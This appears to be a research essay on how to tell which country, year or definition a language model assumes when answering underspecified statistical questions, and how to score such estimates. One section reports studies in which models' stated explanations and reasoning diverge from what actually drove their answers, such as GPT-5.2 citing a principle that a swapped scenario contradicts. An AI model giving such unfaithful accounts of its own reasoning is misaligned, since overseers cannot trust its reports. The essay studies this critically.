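Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the errors are independent for a given class. If the model overestimates most percentages, five answers contain less evidence than the formula implies. The formula also assumes one class for the whole set, although a model could reasonably use American figures for dogs and world figures for malaria. Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2's answers matched many different years, so it is safer to fit each topic separately before combining the results.

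### When a bias looks like a different class

Comparing a model's answers with official statistics, rather than with its own stated-class answers, can make it impossible to tell a biased estimate from a different assumed class. Suppose the true values for country B are always 1.3 times those for country A. A model that assumes A and overestimates everything by 30% will give exactly the same answers as an accurate model that assumes B. Both explanations have the same likelihood on every question, so asking more questions of this kind won't move the ratio of their probabilities from its prior value.

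Suppose that 10% of people smoke in country A and 13% in country B, and that the model answers 13% when the question names no country. The model may be estimating the rate for B, or it may be overestimating the rate for A. Its answers to questions that name each country can distinguish these two explanations.

| Explanation | No country stated | Country A stated | Country B stated |
|---|---|---|---|
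| Assumes A, overestimates by 30% | 13% | 13% | 16.9% |
| Assumes B, accurate | 13% | 10% | 13% |

In the first row, the model's answer when no class is stated matches its answer for A, and in the second it matches its answer for B. This match reveals the assumed class as long as the bias is the same whether or not the question states a class. The bias may differ, because a question that names a country and a year could lead the model to recall a published figure instead of making a rough guess. A model that assumed A could then answer 13% when no class is stated, 10% for A and 13% for B, the same answers as in the second row.

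A model that assumes class A and overestimates by 30% can give the same answer about smoking as an accurate model that assumes class B. A question on which A has the higher rate can distinguish them. If 26% of people own a bicycle in A and 20% in B, the first model answers 33.8% and the second answers 20%. To match B on both questions, a model that assumed A would have to overestimate smoking by 30% and underestimate bicycle ownership by 23%.

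A bias that depends on the topic could still make answers about A look like answers about B. If smoking is more common in B and cycling is less common, a model that overestimates unhealthy habits and underestimates healthy ones in A would have this effect. The set should therefore include both good and bad things that are more common in B, and both kinds that are more common in A.

If a model gives the same answers for two classes even when they are stated, no set of questions can show which one it is using. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) makes a related point about ambiguous questions, using two films called *The Jungle Book*. A model that knows only one of the films can't choose between them, although the question is still ambiguous for everyone else. Similarly, a model that knows only one smoking rate hasn't chosen it over the alternatives.

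### Two attempts at the comparison

The closest precedent for this method concerns opinions rather than statistics. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, had GPT-4o and Claude rate from 1 to 5 how offensive or polite online comments were. They compared these ratings with those of people from different demographic groups, and with the ratings the models gave when told to answer as a person of a given gender, race, age, occupation and education.

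When no group was stated, Claude's offensiveness ratings were 0.19 points further from those of black annotators than from those of white annotators, which suggests a white default. But telling Claude to answer as a black person changed its ratings by 0.15 points on average, and telling it to answer as a white person changed them by 0.16, which does not suggest a white default. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that Claude's ratings when it answers as a black person differ from those that real black annotators give.

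Schäfer and colleagues also tried placebo prompts, which gave irrelevant details such as a star sign or a house number. Some of these changed the ratings more than the demographic details did, though not in a consistent direction. The researchers concluded that neither model had a clear default persona. A similar check for numerical estimates could add an irrelevant sentence to each question. If that moves the answers as much as naming a country does, small differences in fit between countries mean little.

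*Unmasking Implicit Bias* (2025) used only the second kind of comparison, on models' replies to descriptions of social situations. Replies given without a persona were closest to those given with personas who were, among other things, middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born and white, and the study inferred that models default to these traits. But some persona on any list will be the closest, so without a "none of these" option, the method can't distinguish replies that reflect a default persona from replies that reflect no particular persona.

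### Grouping answers without a list of classes

The methods above can find the right class only if the researcher has listed it, but cultural consensus theory needs no list. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed the theory in *Culture as Consensus* (1986) for anthropologists who don't know the correct answers to their interview questions or which interviewees know them. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares using the theory to working out the answer key to a test while grading it.

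The theory relies on the fact that people who know the same answers tend to agree. Let *X*<sub>i</sub> be person *i*'s answers to a set of questions and *T* the shared answer key. If people's errors are independent, the correlation *ρ* between two people's answers is

$$\rho(X_i,X_j)=\rho(X_i,T)\,\rho(X_j,T).$$

Suppose three people's answers correlate at 0.72 (first and second), 0.63 (first and third) and 0.56 (second and third). The first person's correlation with the key is then √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9, and the others' are 0.8 and 0.7. The estimated key is an average of everyone's answers, with more weight on the people who know more.

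Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, extended the theory to numerical answers and to groups with different keys. If person *i* uses key *T*<sub>i</sub> and person *j* uses key *T*<sub>j</sub>, the formula gains a third factor:

$$\rho(X_i,X_j)=\rho(X_i,T_i)\,\rho(X_j,T_j)\,\rho(T_i,T_j).$$

People with the same key therefore agree more than people with different keys, and the pattern of correlations shows roughly how many keys there are. In a simulation with three groups of 20 people and 30 questions, the method put everyone in the correct group. It could also recover groups with as few as six people.

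For language models, the respondents could be different models, or one model asked in different wordings or languages. If a model assumed one country in English and another in Chinese, as Wang and Suresh found for laws and public services, its answers should form two groups. Each group's answer key would be only a list of numbers, so someone would still have to work out which reference class it described.

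The 1.3-times problem affects this method too. If one key is always 1.3 times another, the correlation between them is exactly 1, so the third factor disappears and the two groups look like one. Anders and colleagues note that highly correlated keys can merge like this. Their model also allows for each person tending to answer too high or too low, but assumes that these tendencies average roughly zero within each group. If every respondent overestimated by 30%, the estimated key would be too high, and it would be impossible to tell from the answers.

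Language models may share errors because they learn from similar texts. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, asked ten models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and compared the models' consensus with that of people in ten countries. On religious values, the consensus answers matched for 80% of questions in the five countries with less ethnic diversity and for all questions in the other five. On science and technology, they matched for only 48% of questions in the less diverse countries and 36% in the others, even though the models agreed with each other more than people did.

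Models can give similar answers that don't match those of any human group in the study. Five of the ten models were versions of Qwen, which probably increased the agreement among the models. The prompts named the country, so the study doesn't show which country the models' answers would reflect by default.

### Chains of predictions

The methods so far compare single numbers, but the values in a class have a distribution. Men's lifespans, for example, vary within every country, and their average and spread differ between countries. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried to recover such distributions from GPT-4 with a technique that psychologists had used on people.

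Researchers told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live. If it predicted 78, a program drew a random age between 1 and 78, perhaps 31, and asked GPT-4 about a man of that age in a new prompt. The program repeated this 12 times to form a chain, and ran 100 chains from random starting ages. The starting age has less and less influence as a chain continues, while GPT-4's assumptions about lifespans affect every step.

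To see where the chain ends up, let *h* be the lifespan and *d* the current age. Suppose that the model picks each prediction at random from its posterior distribution *p*(*h* | *d*), as a Bayesian would after learning the man's age, and that the program draws ages in the way the model expects. If the lifespans at one step follow the model's prior *p*(*h*), those at the next step, *h*′, follow

$$\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\sum_h p(d\mid h)\,p(h)=\sum_d p(h'\mid d)\,p(d)=p(h').$$

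The prior therefore stays the same from one step to the next. Under mild conditions it is the only distribution that does, and chains from any starting point converge to it. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

Zhu and Griffiths used the chains for six everyday quantities.

| Quantity | Upper limit for the starting values | Steps until the chains settled |
|---|---|---|
| Men's lifespans | 150 years | 2 |
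| Films' box-office takings | $3,000 million | 11 |
| Length of poems | 200 lines | 10 |
| Pharaohs' reigns | 100 years | 8 |
| Films' running times | 800 minutes | 5 |
| Baking times for cakes | 120 minutes | 3 |

The most common values matched those from earlier experiments with people, although the researchers had to compare them by eye because the human results were available only as charts. The largest difference was for pharaohs' reigns, where GPT-4's predictions were more realistic. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, apparently because they think of modern lifespans, and so seem to use the wrong reference class.

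Researchers could compare GPT-4's distribution of lifespans with the real distributions for different countries and generations, which Zhu and Griffiths didn't do. A distribution gives more to compare than an average does, but overestimates based on one country could still look like accurate estimates based on a healthier one.

A more basic objection is that the proof requires the model to sample its answers at random from its posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows what can happen if it doesn't. In another of Zhu and Griffiths's experiments, GPT-4 was given the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in the next hundred. The program then used this prediction to generate ten new flips. Most chains ended with nearly all heads or nearly all tails, as if GPT-4's prior favored extremely biased coins.

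A model with no such expectation could produce the same pattern. Suppose it always repeats the proportion it has seen, so after three heads in ten flips it predicts heads 30% of the time. Its next ten flips will contain three heads on average, but they could contain two or five. The proportion will therefore drift until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. Of the chains that start with three heads, 30% end with all heads and 70% with all tails. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

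Cui and Yu test this by changing the starting value. The final distribution shouldn't depend on it if the model samples from a posterior, but it will if the model repeats what it has seen. In the coin experiment, GPT-4o mini's results depended on the starting value almost exactly as this rule predicts, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed centred on 50% for every starting value. In the lifespan experiment, all the models reached similar distributions regardless of the starting value. Cui and Yu didn't test the original GPT-4, so they can't say whether its coin results were false.

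A model can pass this test and still mislead researchers. Suppose its estimate is 78 for every man younger than 78. Almost all chains would settle at 78 from any starting age, which would suggest that nearly all men die at that age. The final average would be a reasonable estimate, but the spread would be meaningless.

Later work on similar chains weakens the theory further. Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) point out in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* that a model's answers to different questions needn't be consistent with any single distribution. The chain still settles, but on a compromise between the answers. This compromise might not correspond to any class, like the 15.5% from averaging reports from three different years.

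### Asking the model which class it used

Asking the model which class it used takes much less work. A model that answers 20% can say that it was thinking of American adults, but it may have made up this plausible explanation afterwards. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year a model states can differ from the one its verb tenses imply, so the class it states may also differ from the one behind its estimates.

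Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, found a similar gap for priors. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how strongly patient characteristics predict an illness or its progress, and separately inferred its priors from its predictions. The stated and inferred priors differed on all five medical tasks, by 0.15 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1.

Other experiments give more reason to trust what models report. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people, one of whom was Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each person's choices followed randomly assigned weights on five features, such as ceiling height, and the training examples showed only the choices. The models were then asked in new conversations how much weight they gave each feature, and their answers correlated at 0.54 and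 0.50 with the weights inferred from their own choices. Further training on accurate reports raised both correlations to about 0.75.

The models can't have guessed these weights from common sense, because the weights were random and versions without the training did little or no better than chance. But a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. Each of 18 models answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer to a slightly different question, with and without seeing the explanation. The measure of success was

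$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}},$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. It ranged from 11% to 37%. Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

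The same kind of test works for reference classes. Suppose a model answers 20% and gives the class as American cigarette smokers in 2025. A researcher can explicitly ask for the figure for that class in a new conversation. If the model now answers 9%, the reported class doesn't explain the 20%. If it answers 20% again, the researcher should also ask about several other classes for which the model should be able to give a different figure. The report passes only if those answers change, because the model might otherwise be giving 20% for any class.

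*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates the general idea by adding one word to a story. A model might call Jordan generous for staying late to finish a colleague's report, but change its judgement if Jordan "secretly" stayed late. For smoking, the equivalent edit adds "American" before "adults", which should make little difference if the estimate was already for Americans. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has the model suggest an edit that would change its answer, then checks whether the answer changes. Both tests need repeated runs because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out, answers and explanations can vary even when the prompt is identical.

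When a model reasons before it answers, its written reasoning may reveal more than its final reply. *Lie to Me* (2026) studied whether such models acknowledged hints that researchers had put in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B did so in its reasoning about 93% of the time but almost never in its answers, though these are rough figures from a keyword search. The overall acknowledgement rate in the study was 70% by one counting method and 83% by another.

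A model may have assumed a country even if its reasoning never mentions one. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Asking the model about its assumption can also prompt an answer that has little to do with the estimate. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often tell that a question is ambiguous when asked, but otherwise choose one interpretation without mentioning it. A model that carefully describes possible smoking rates when questioned may not have considered any of them when it answered 20%.

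The class a model says it used is worth adding to the list of candidates, perhaps with a higher prior, but it still has to fit the answers the model gave when the question named no class.

### Wording and answer format

A model's default can change with the format of its answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models to name things such as a colour or an occupation, in ordinary chat or in JSON, a format that programs can read easily. In JSON, 31 of the 44 models gave more generic answers. Claude Fable never chose cerulean as its colour in chat but always did in JSON. The study attributes such defaults to a model in a particular format, not to the model in general.

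Those questions had no correct answers, but the format can affect numerical estimates too. In one experiment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) had models give several estimates for problems that Bayes's theorem can solve. Asking for a weight with each estimate raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights to combine the estimates, instead of counting each equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights changed the estimates themselves.

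Asking the two sets of questions in different formats could create a false match between classes. Suppose a researcher asks the questions that leave the class unstated in chat, and the ones that state it in JSON. If JSON raises every answer by a few points, the chat answers will look like those for a class with lower values. Using the same format for both sets avoids this error, but the inferred class may still apply only to that format. Similarly, the American default in Wang and Suresh's audit depended on the instruction to give only one answer.

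Researchers can check whether the assumed class depends on wording or format by repeating the comparison with several wordings and formats and calculating a separate posterior for each. If the probability that the model assumes country A is 88% in chat and 20% in JSON, averaging the two would hide the effect of the format.

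## Scoring one estimate against several true values

An underspecified question has a different true value for each candidate class, so a grader needs a rule for scoring an answer against them, even after inferring which class the model probably used. The table describes four rules for an answer *x*, where *t*<sub>c</sub> is the true value for class *c*.

| Rule | Error on one question |
|---|---|
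| Fixed class | (*x* − *t*<sub>c</sub>)² for one class that the grader names before the test |
| Best match | The smallest (*x* − *t*<sub>c</sub>)² over all candidate classes |
| Weighted average | The average of (*x* − *t*<sub>c</sub>)² over all candidate classes, with a weight for each class |
| Held-out class | (*x* − *t*<sub>c</sub>)² for the class that best fits the model's answers to other questions |

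Zhao and colleagues applied two of these rules to years, using a fixed class for their target-year score and the best match for their best-year score.

The rules can give the same answer very different scores. In the earlier example, the answer was 20% for adult smoking, and there were seven candidate classes. The error is 10.9 points if the grader has chosen American cigarette smokers in 2025, but 0.1 points for the best match, American tobacco use in 2015. With the seven classes weighted equally, the average squared error is 27.9, the same as if the answer had missed every true value by 5.3 points. The held-out rule gives no result here because it needs other questions.

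Suppose a test asks what percentage of adults smoked in each of four places in 2024, without specifying whether "smoked" means cigarettes or all tobacco. The true values below come from the WHO, except for the American cigarette figure, which comes from the household survey. The four models and their answers are invented.

| Place | Cigarettes | All tobacco | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
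|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.9% | 15.6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 30% |
| World | 13.8% | 19.5% | 21% | 20% | 17% | 35% |
| South-East Asia | 5.9% | 23.4% | 25% | 6% | 15% | 40% |
| Western Pacific | 22.2% | 22.9% | 21% | 22% | 23% | 45% |

The next table gives each model's typical error, the square root of its average squared error, in percentage points. For the held-out rule, the grader leaves out each place in turn, finds the definition that best fits the answers for the other three, and uses it to score the answer for the omitted place.

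| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed class, cigarettes | 10.8 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 25.2 |
| Fixed class, all tobacco | 1.6 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| Best match | 1.4 | 0.3 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| Average with equal weights | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 21.6 |
| Held-out class | 1.6 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 17.4 |

Model A's answers are all within two points of the figures for tobacco use, but it scores badly if the grader uses only the figures for cigarettes. Model B's answers switch between the two definitions, and it comes first under best-match scoring. But under the held-out rule, its 6% for South-East Asia counts as 17.4 points too low, because its answers for the other three places fit the figures for all tobacco slightly better than those for cigarettes. Model C's answers fall between the two definitions, and it scores best when both have equal weight, although its 15% for South-East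 Asia is more than eight points from either true value.

### What best-match scoring rewards

Best-match scoring gives a random guess more chances to be right. Suppose an answer counts as correct if it falls within a band around the true value, and a random guess falls in any one band 10% of the time. With five candidate classes whose bands don't overlap, a random guess will count as correct 50% of the time.

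Suppose an answer matches a true value if it is within one percentage point of it. A random guess between 0% and 30% then has about a 7% chance of matching the smoking figure for a particular one of the seven classes, but a 35% chance of matching at least one, even though some of the figures are close enough for their one-point bands to overlap.

The held-out rule keeps a random guesser's success rate in the five-band example at 10%, because the guesser's other answers don't help predict the next one. The scored questions need to be different from the ones used to choose the class. If a grader chose the best of the five classes on 20 questions and then scored those same questions, a random guesser would get nearly 20% right.

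*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which two doctors disagree about whether a patient has a disease, so a coin flip will always match one of them.

Best-match scoring also penalizes hedging. Suppose the true values for two classes are 10 and 20. Answers of 10 and 20 each get a squared error of 0, while 15 gets 25. But if the asker is equally likely to mean either class, 15 has an expected squared error of 25, compared with 50 for 10 or 20. The rule therefore rewards a model for committing to a class without naming it.

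The same thing happens with probabilities. The claim that more than 15% of adults smoke is true of tobacco use worldwide and false of cigarette smoking in the United States. A forecaster who thinks an asker is equally likely to mean either should give the claim a probability of 50%. Scored against whichever answer it matches best, that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25, the worst possible under this method, while forecasts of 0% and 100% both get a perfect 0. Best-match scoring is therefore not a proper scoring rule.

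It also rewards answering the easiest version of the question. If a model can give the American rate exactly but the world rate only roughly, it can score well by always giving the American one, even when the conversation suggests that the asker wants the world rate.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) found a similar problem when graders don't specify which statistic they want. In a simulation with 100,000 forecasts of an asset's value, one forecaster knew and reported each day's true mean, while another always answered 0.05. The second did slightly better by average absolute error (0.96 compared with 0.97), which tends to be lowest for forecasts near the median, and the median was less than half the mean. The informed forecaster did much better by squared error (5.07 compared with 7.61), which tends to be lowest for forecasts near the mean. Gneiting concluded that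 graders should either ask for a specific statistic or announce the scoring rule in advance. Similarly, a stated-class question specifies the reference class before the model answers.

Best-match error is useful for training models on incomplete labels. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) gives an example in which one label narrows an animal down to felines and another to animals with tufted ears. Only the caracal fits both, so a model that minimizes best-match error on both labels will predict a caracal. According to the same work, the computer scientist Eyke Hüllermeier called this approach "optimistic" because it interprets each label in the way that best fits the prediction.

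*Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* (Cabannes, Rudi and Bach, 2020) proves that the method recovers the correct answer if that answer is the only one that appears in every set of candidates. In one of the paper's examples, averaging over the candidates and preparing for the worst case both lead to a wrong compromise.

An underspecified test doesn't meet this condition, because American figures and world figures are both candidates for every question and nothing rules either out. The held-out rule adds the missing constraint by requiring one class to fit many answers.

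### Averaging over possible truths

Medical researchers face a related problem when experts disagree about a diagnosis. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, tested programs that identify skin conditions from photographs. Dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions for each case, out of 419 possibilities, and often disagreed. Earlier work combined their rankings into a single correct answer. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to draw 1,000 plausible versions of the truth, scored the programs against every version and averaged the results:

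$$\text{accuracy}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\lambda}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y(\lambda)\in C(x)\}\big].$$

Here *λ* is one possible set of probabilities for the conditions in case *x*, *y*(*λ*) is the most probable condition under *λ*, and *C*(*x*) is the program's list of three guesses.

In one case, the most probable condition was a hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, in some versions of the truth and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, in others. One program listed both and was right in every version, while another left out melanoma and was right in only 70%. Best-match scoring would have given both programs full marks. Over the whole test, a program's accuracy could vary by up to 4% between the most and least favourable versions.

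The comparison with reference classes is limited because a patient has some condition whether or not the doctors agree, so better evidence can reduce the uncertainty. The American and world smoking rates, however, are both correct, and surveying more smokers won't show which one an asker meant. The weights have to come from information about what askers want, which graders rarely have.

The choice of weights can change which model scores best. In the test of four places, Model A has the lowest average squared error if the weight on cigarettes is below about 17%, Model B if it is above about 80%, and Model C in between. Stutz and colleagues had a similar difficulty in deciding how far to trust the dermatologists, so they reported results for a range of assumptions. A grader can likewise report results for a range of weights.

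Scoring against only the most popular answer can make an accurate model look badly calibrated. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences that 100 people had labelled according to whether the second sentence followed from the first. They constructed a perfect predictor of these labels, which gave an answer 60% if 60 people chose it. Its top answer always matched the majority, but its average confidence was only about 75%, so its calibration error was 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, got 0.14 and so looked better calibrated. Similarly, a model that correctly reported that 60% of askers mean American adults and 40% mean adults worldwide would look underconfident if the grader always counted the American reading as correct.

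Another option is to report all the scores without combining them. Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed this for research in 2016 as multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis for every reasonable way of processing the data. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes "estimate-centric" interpretations of the results, which focus on the estimates themselves, from "specification-centric" ones, which focus on the choices that produced them.

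Showing how the choice of reference class changes the estimate's error is more informative than counting how many of the seven smoking figures are close to 20%. The count would mean little, because a grader could raise it by adding American tobacco use in 2014 and 2016. Weighting the figures equally has the same weakness. For American adults in 2024, changing the definition from cigarettes to any tobacco product or e-cigarette reduces the error from 10.1 points to 1.2.

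AI agents have made it easier to try many versions of an analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that agents working independently on the same data reached different but defensible results, and recommends treating their output as a distribution. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) plots these results as multiples of a study's published estimate and marks the choices behind each one. A grader who tries many reference classes will also find some good matches by chance. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes statistical methods that correct for testing many versions of an analysis.

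### When a narrow interval is overconfident

The width of a good interval also depends on whether the class is fixed. Suppose a forecaster thinks an asker is equally likely to mean either of two classes. The forecaster's estimates for them are 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 2. The overall variance is the variance within each class plus the variance between them. Each estimate is 5 away from their mean of 15, so

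$$\underbrace{2^2}_{\text{within classes}}+\underbrace{5^2}_{\text{between classes}}=29, \qquad \sqrt{29}\approx 5.4.$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval for the class centred on 10 runs from 6.7 to 13.3. It is well calibrated if the asker has specified that class. If the asker hasn't specified a class, it contains the value they want only about 45% of the time, because it almost never contains the other class's value.

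A 90% interval that allows for both classes has to run from about 7.4 to 22.6. This is accurate but not very helpful, since it includes numbers around 15 that are unlikely for either class. Giving two intervals and naming the class for each would be more useful to the asker.

Models often behave as if they had settled on one interpretation. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) took 539 factual questions with a single correct answer and removed an important detail from each. The five models they tested almost never asked for clarification. They mostly chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. Measures of the models' uncertainty were lower for these answers than for wrong answers to clear questions. The researchers didn't ask for numerical intervals or test reasoning models, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that many narrow intervals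 leave out uncertainty about what the asker meant.

Researchers who widen a model's intervals have to decide whose true values the intervals should contain. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied this problem for lists of possible skin conditions. Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to set a threshold, so that a model's lists contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. When the researchers set the threshold using only the top-voted diagnosis for each case and aimed for a rate of 72%, the lists fell about 10% short on the diagnoses that individual experts had given.

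They closed this gap by drawing several diagnoses for each case in proportion to the experts' support for them. In theory, this guarantees a rate below the target, such as 80% for a target of 90%, but in practice the rate was close to the target. The guarantee is also an average over cases and diagnoses. If a grader used the same method with a mixture of American and world figures, a good overall rate could hide a poor one for either class.

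### Separating bad calibration from a different class

Some of these rules might distinguish a badly calibrated model from one that answered a different but reasonable question. Suppose a model gives 90% intervals for 100 underspecified questions. The grader uses half of the questions to find the class that fits best, which turns out to be the world's adults. On the other 50, the intervals contain 20 of the American values and 44 of the world values. A calibrated model's intervals would contain about 45, so 44 is a good result. The grader could conclude that the model is well calibrated and that its American score is poor because its estimates were for a different class. If the intervals had fit every candidate class badly, the grader would attribute the poor score to the model's calibration instead.

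This reasoning depends on five premises, one of which is that the list includes the class the model used. Suppose a model counts e-cigarettes as tobacco and answers 18.8% for the United States, which is exactly right under that definition. A grader whose list has only cigarettes (9.9%) and WHO's figure for tobacco (15.6%) would record an error of more than three percentage points.

The grader must also write the list before seeing the answers. Otherwise the grader could excuse an answer of 28%, which is well above all seven smoking figures, as WHO's unadjusted rate of tobacco use in France.

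The true values for different classes need to be far apart compared with the model's errors. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and let *d*<sub>q</sub> be the gap between two classes' true values on question *q*. The probability that the wrong class fits better is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{\sum_q d_q^2}}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If *σ* is 5 points, the world question alone, with a gap of 5.7 points between cigarettes and all tobacco, picks the wrong definition 28% of the time. All four places together reduce this to about 3%. But almost all of the improvement comes from South-East Asia, where the gap is 17.5 points. Without it, the grader would still be wrong about 21% of the time.

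Questions on which the classes have similar values are also useful, because they show estimation error separately from the choice of class. In the Western Pacific, the rates for cigarettes and for all tobacco are less than a percentage point apart, so any large error must be an estimation error, whichever definition the model used. For medical tests, Elangovan and colleagues similarly recommend scoring cases where experts agree separately from cases where they don't.

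In one of their tasks, identifying medical devices in chest X-rays, radiologists scored 0.98 out of 1 when the experts who set the correct answers had agreed, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. When those experts were split three to two, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76, so the models appeared to be better. Ruiz (2026), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, also found that disagreement changed which models did best. Larger models tended to do best when people agreed on how to label social media posts, but often did worse than medium-sized ones when people disagreed.

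The fourth premise is that one class fits the whole set of questions. If a model sensibly uses different classes for different topics, the held-out rule will penalise it unless the grader sorts the questions by topic in advance and finds a class for each topic. But smaller groups provide less evidence, and a group with only one question has none to hold out.

Finally, the class has to suit the asker's purpose. Scores can show that a model used a class accurately and consistently, but not that the class fits that purpose.

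Even if all five premises hold, a constant bias can look like a different reference class, so the grader still needs questions that state the class. If a model's 90% intervals contain only half of the true values on those questions, an unstated class can't be the reason for the misses. If they contain about 90%, but far fewer of the true values for the American class when the question states no class, class mismatch is a much better explanation. The held-out rule can then help identify the class.

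### Four patterns in the answers

Model A's answers all follow the tobacco figures, differing from them by one to two points. If it also gives about 10% when asked for the American cigarette rate, its large error against the cigarette figures comes mostly from class mismatch, and the small differences from the tobacco figures are estimation errors. If it still answers 17%, it may be overestimating cigarette smoking, in which case those small differences are not estimation errors.

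Model B matches a different class each time. This can be reasonable when the questions cover different topics, but here the definition changes from place to place for no apparent reason. Someone comparing its answers would conclude that smoking is twice as common worldwide as in the United States (20% and 10%), when the gap is about four points with either definition. Its 6% for South-East Asia would also make the region look far below the world average, although tobacco use there is above average. These comparisons are badly wrong even though each answer is close to a true value. If Model B named the definition with each answer, the grader could score each one against the right definition, and the reader would know not to compare answers that use different definitions.

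Model C's answers usually fall between the true values for the different classes. It might be hedging because it isn't clear which definition the asker wants, blending figures it has learned, or using a class that isn't on the list. Its intervals could help distinguish these explanations. If its answer of 15% for South-East Asia is a deliberate hedge, the interval should include both 5.9% and 23.4%. An interval from 13% to 17% would make hedging an unlikely explanation.

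Model D's answers are the best evidence of estimation error among the four models because they fall outside the range of the candidate classes, particularly for the Western Pacific, where its answer of 45% is at least 22 points above any candidate value. But they could still refer to a class missing from the list, such as men in an earlier year, since WHO estimates that 49.8% of the world's men used tobacco in 2000. If Model D gives accurate figures once the questions state the year and include both sexes, the list was missing a class, but if it answers 45% again for the Western Pacific in 2024, the estimate is wrong.

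## What two benchmarks of estimation leave unstated

Two benchmarks from late 2025 compared real models' estimates with survey and company data. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) used ten American datasets on subjects such as health, income and crime. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked for 178 statistics about health, pay and company finance. Both papers reported large errors and concluded that the models did poorly. But some of their questions don't say which country, year or group of companies they refer to, so part of the error could come from models assuming a different reference class from the one in the data.

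### American surveys and a question without a country

Plečko and colleagues set 169 tasks. In 75 of them, the question gives one characteristic, such as a person's age, and asks about an outcome, such as marijuana use. The other 94 combine two to five characteristics, for example by asking about diabetes given a person's age, sex and income.

The researchers asked in two ways. One was the direct question "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?", with lettered answers for yes and no. They calculated the model's estimate from the probabilities of the two letters, so 0.01 for yes and 0.03 for no became 25%. The other was to ask for the probability itself, with 22 options: 0%, 100% and twenty bands of five points each. They used the midpoint of the band the model chose.

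A task's score depends on *g*, the average gap between the model's probabilities and the survey's rates, and on *g*₀, the same gap for a simple guess:

$$\text{score}=100\times\max\!\left(1-\frac{g}{g_0},\,0\right).$$

For yes-or-no questions, one simple guess is 50% for everyone. In the tasks with several characteristics, the researchers also tried guessing 0% if at most half the population has the outcome and 100% otherwise. They used whichever guess was closer to the truth. The table shows the best average scores among the open models, whose weights anyone can download.

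| Way of asking | One characteristic | Two to five characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22 | 17 |
| Stated probability | 41 | 33 |

These models included versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral, Phi-4 and DeepSeek. Two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, did better on a subset of 63 tasks. But guessing the overall American average for every group would score 46 on that subset, and using this guess as the zero point would bring every model's score close to zero.

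The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the overall average comes from the same survey as the correct answers and so already has the right reference class. Suppose an illness affects 10% of younger and 20% of older Americans, and the two groups are equally large. A model answers 20% and 40%, which are exactly right for another country. Its average gap is 15 points, the same as for a guess that nobody is ill, so it scores 0. Answering with the American average of 15% for both groups scores 67, even though it misses that the illness is more common among older people, which the model got right.

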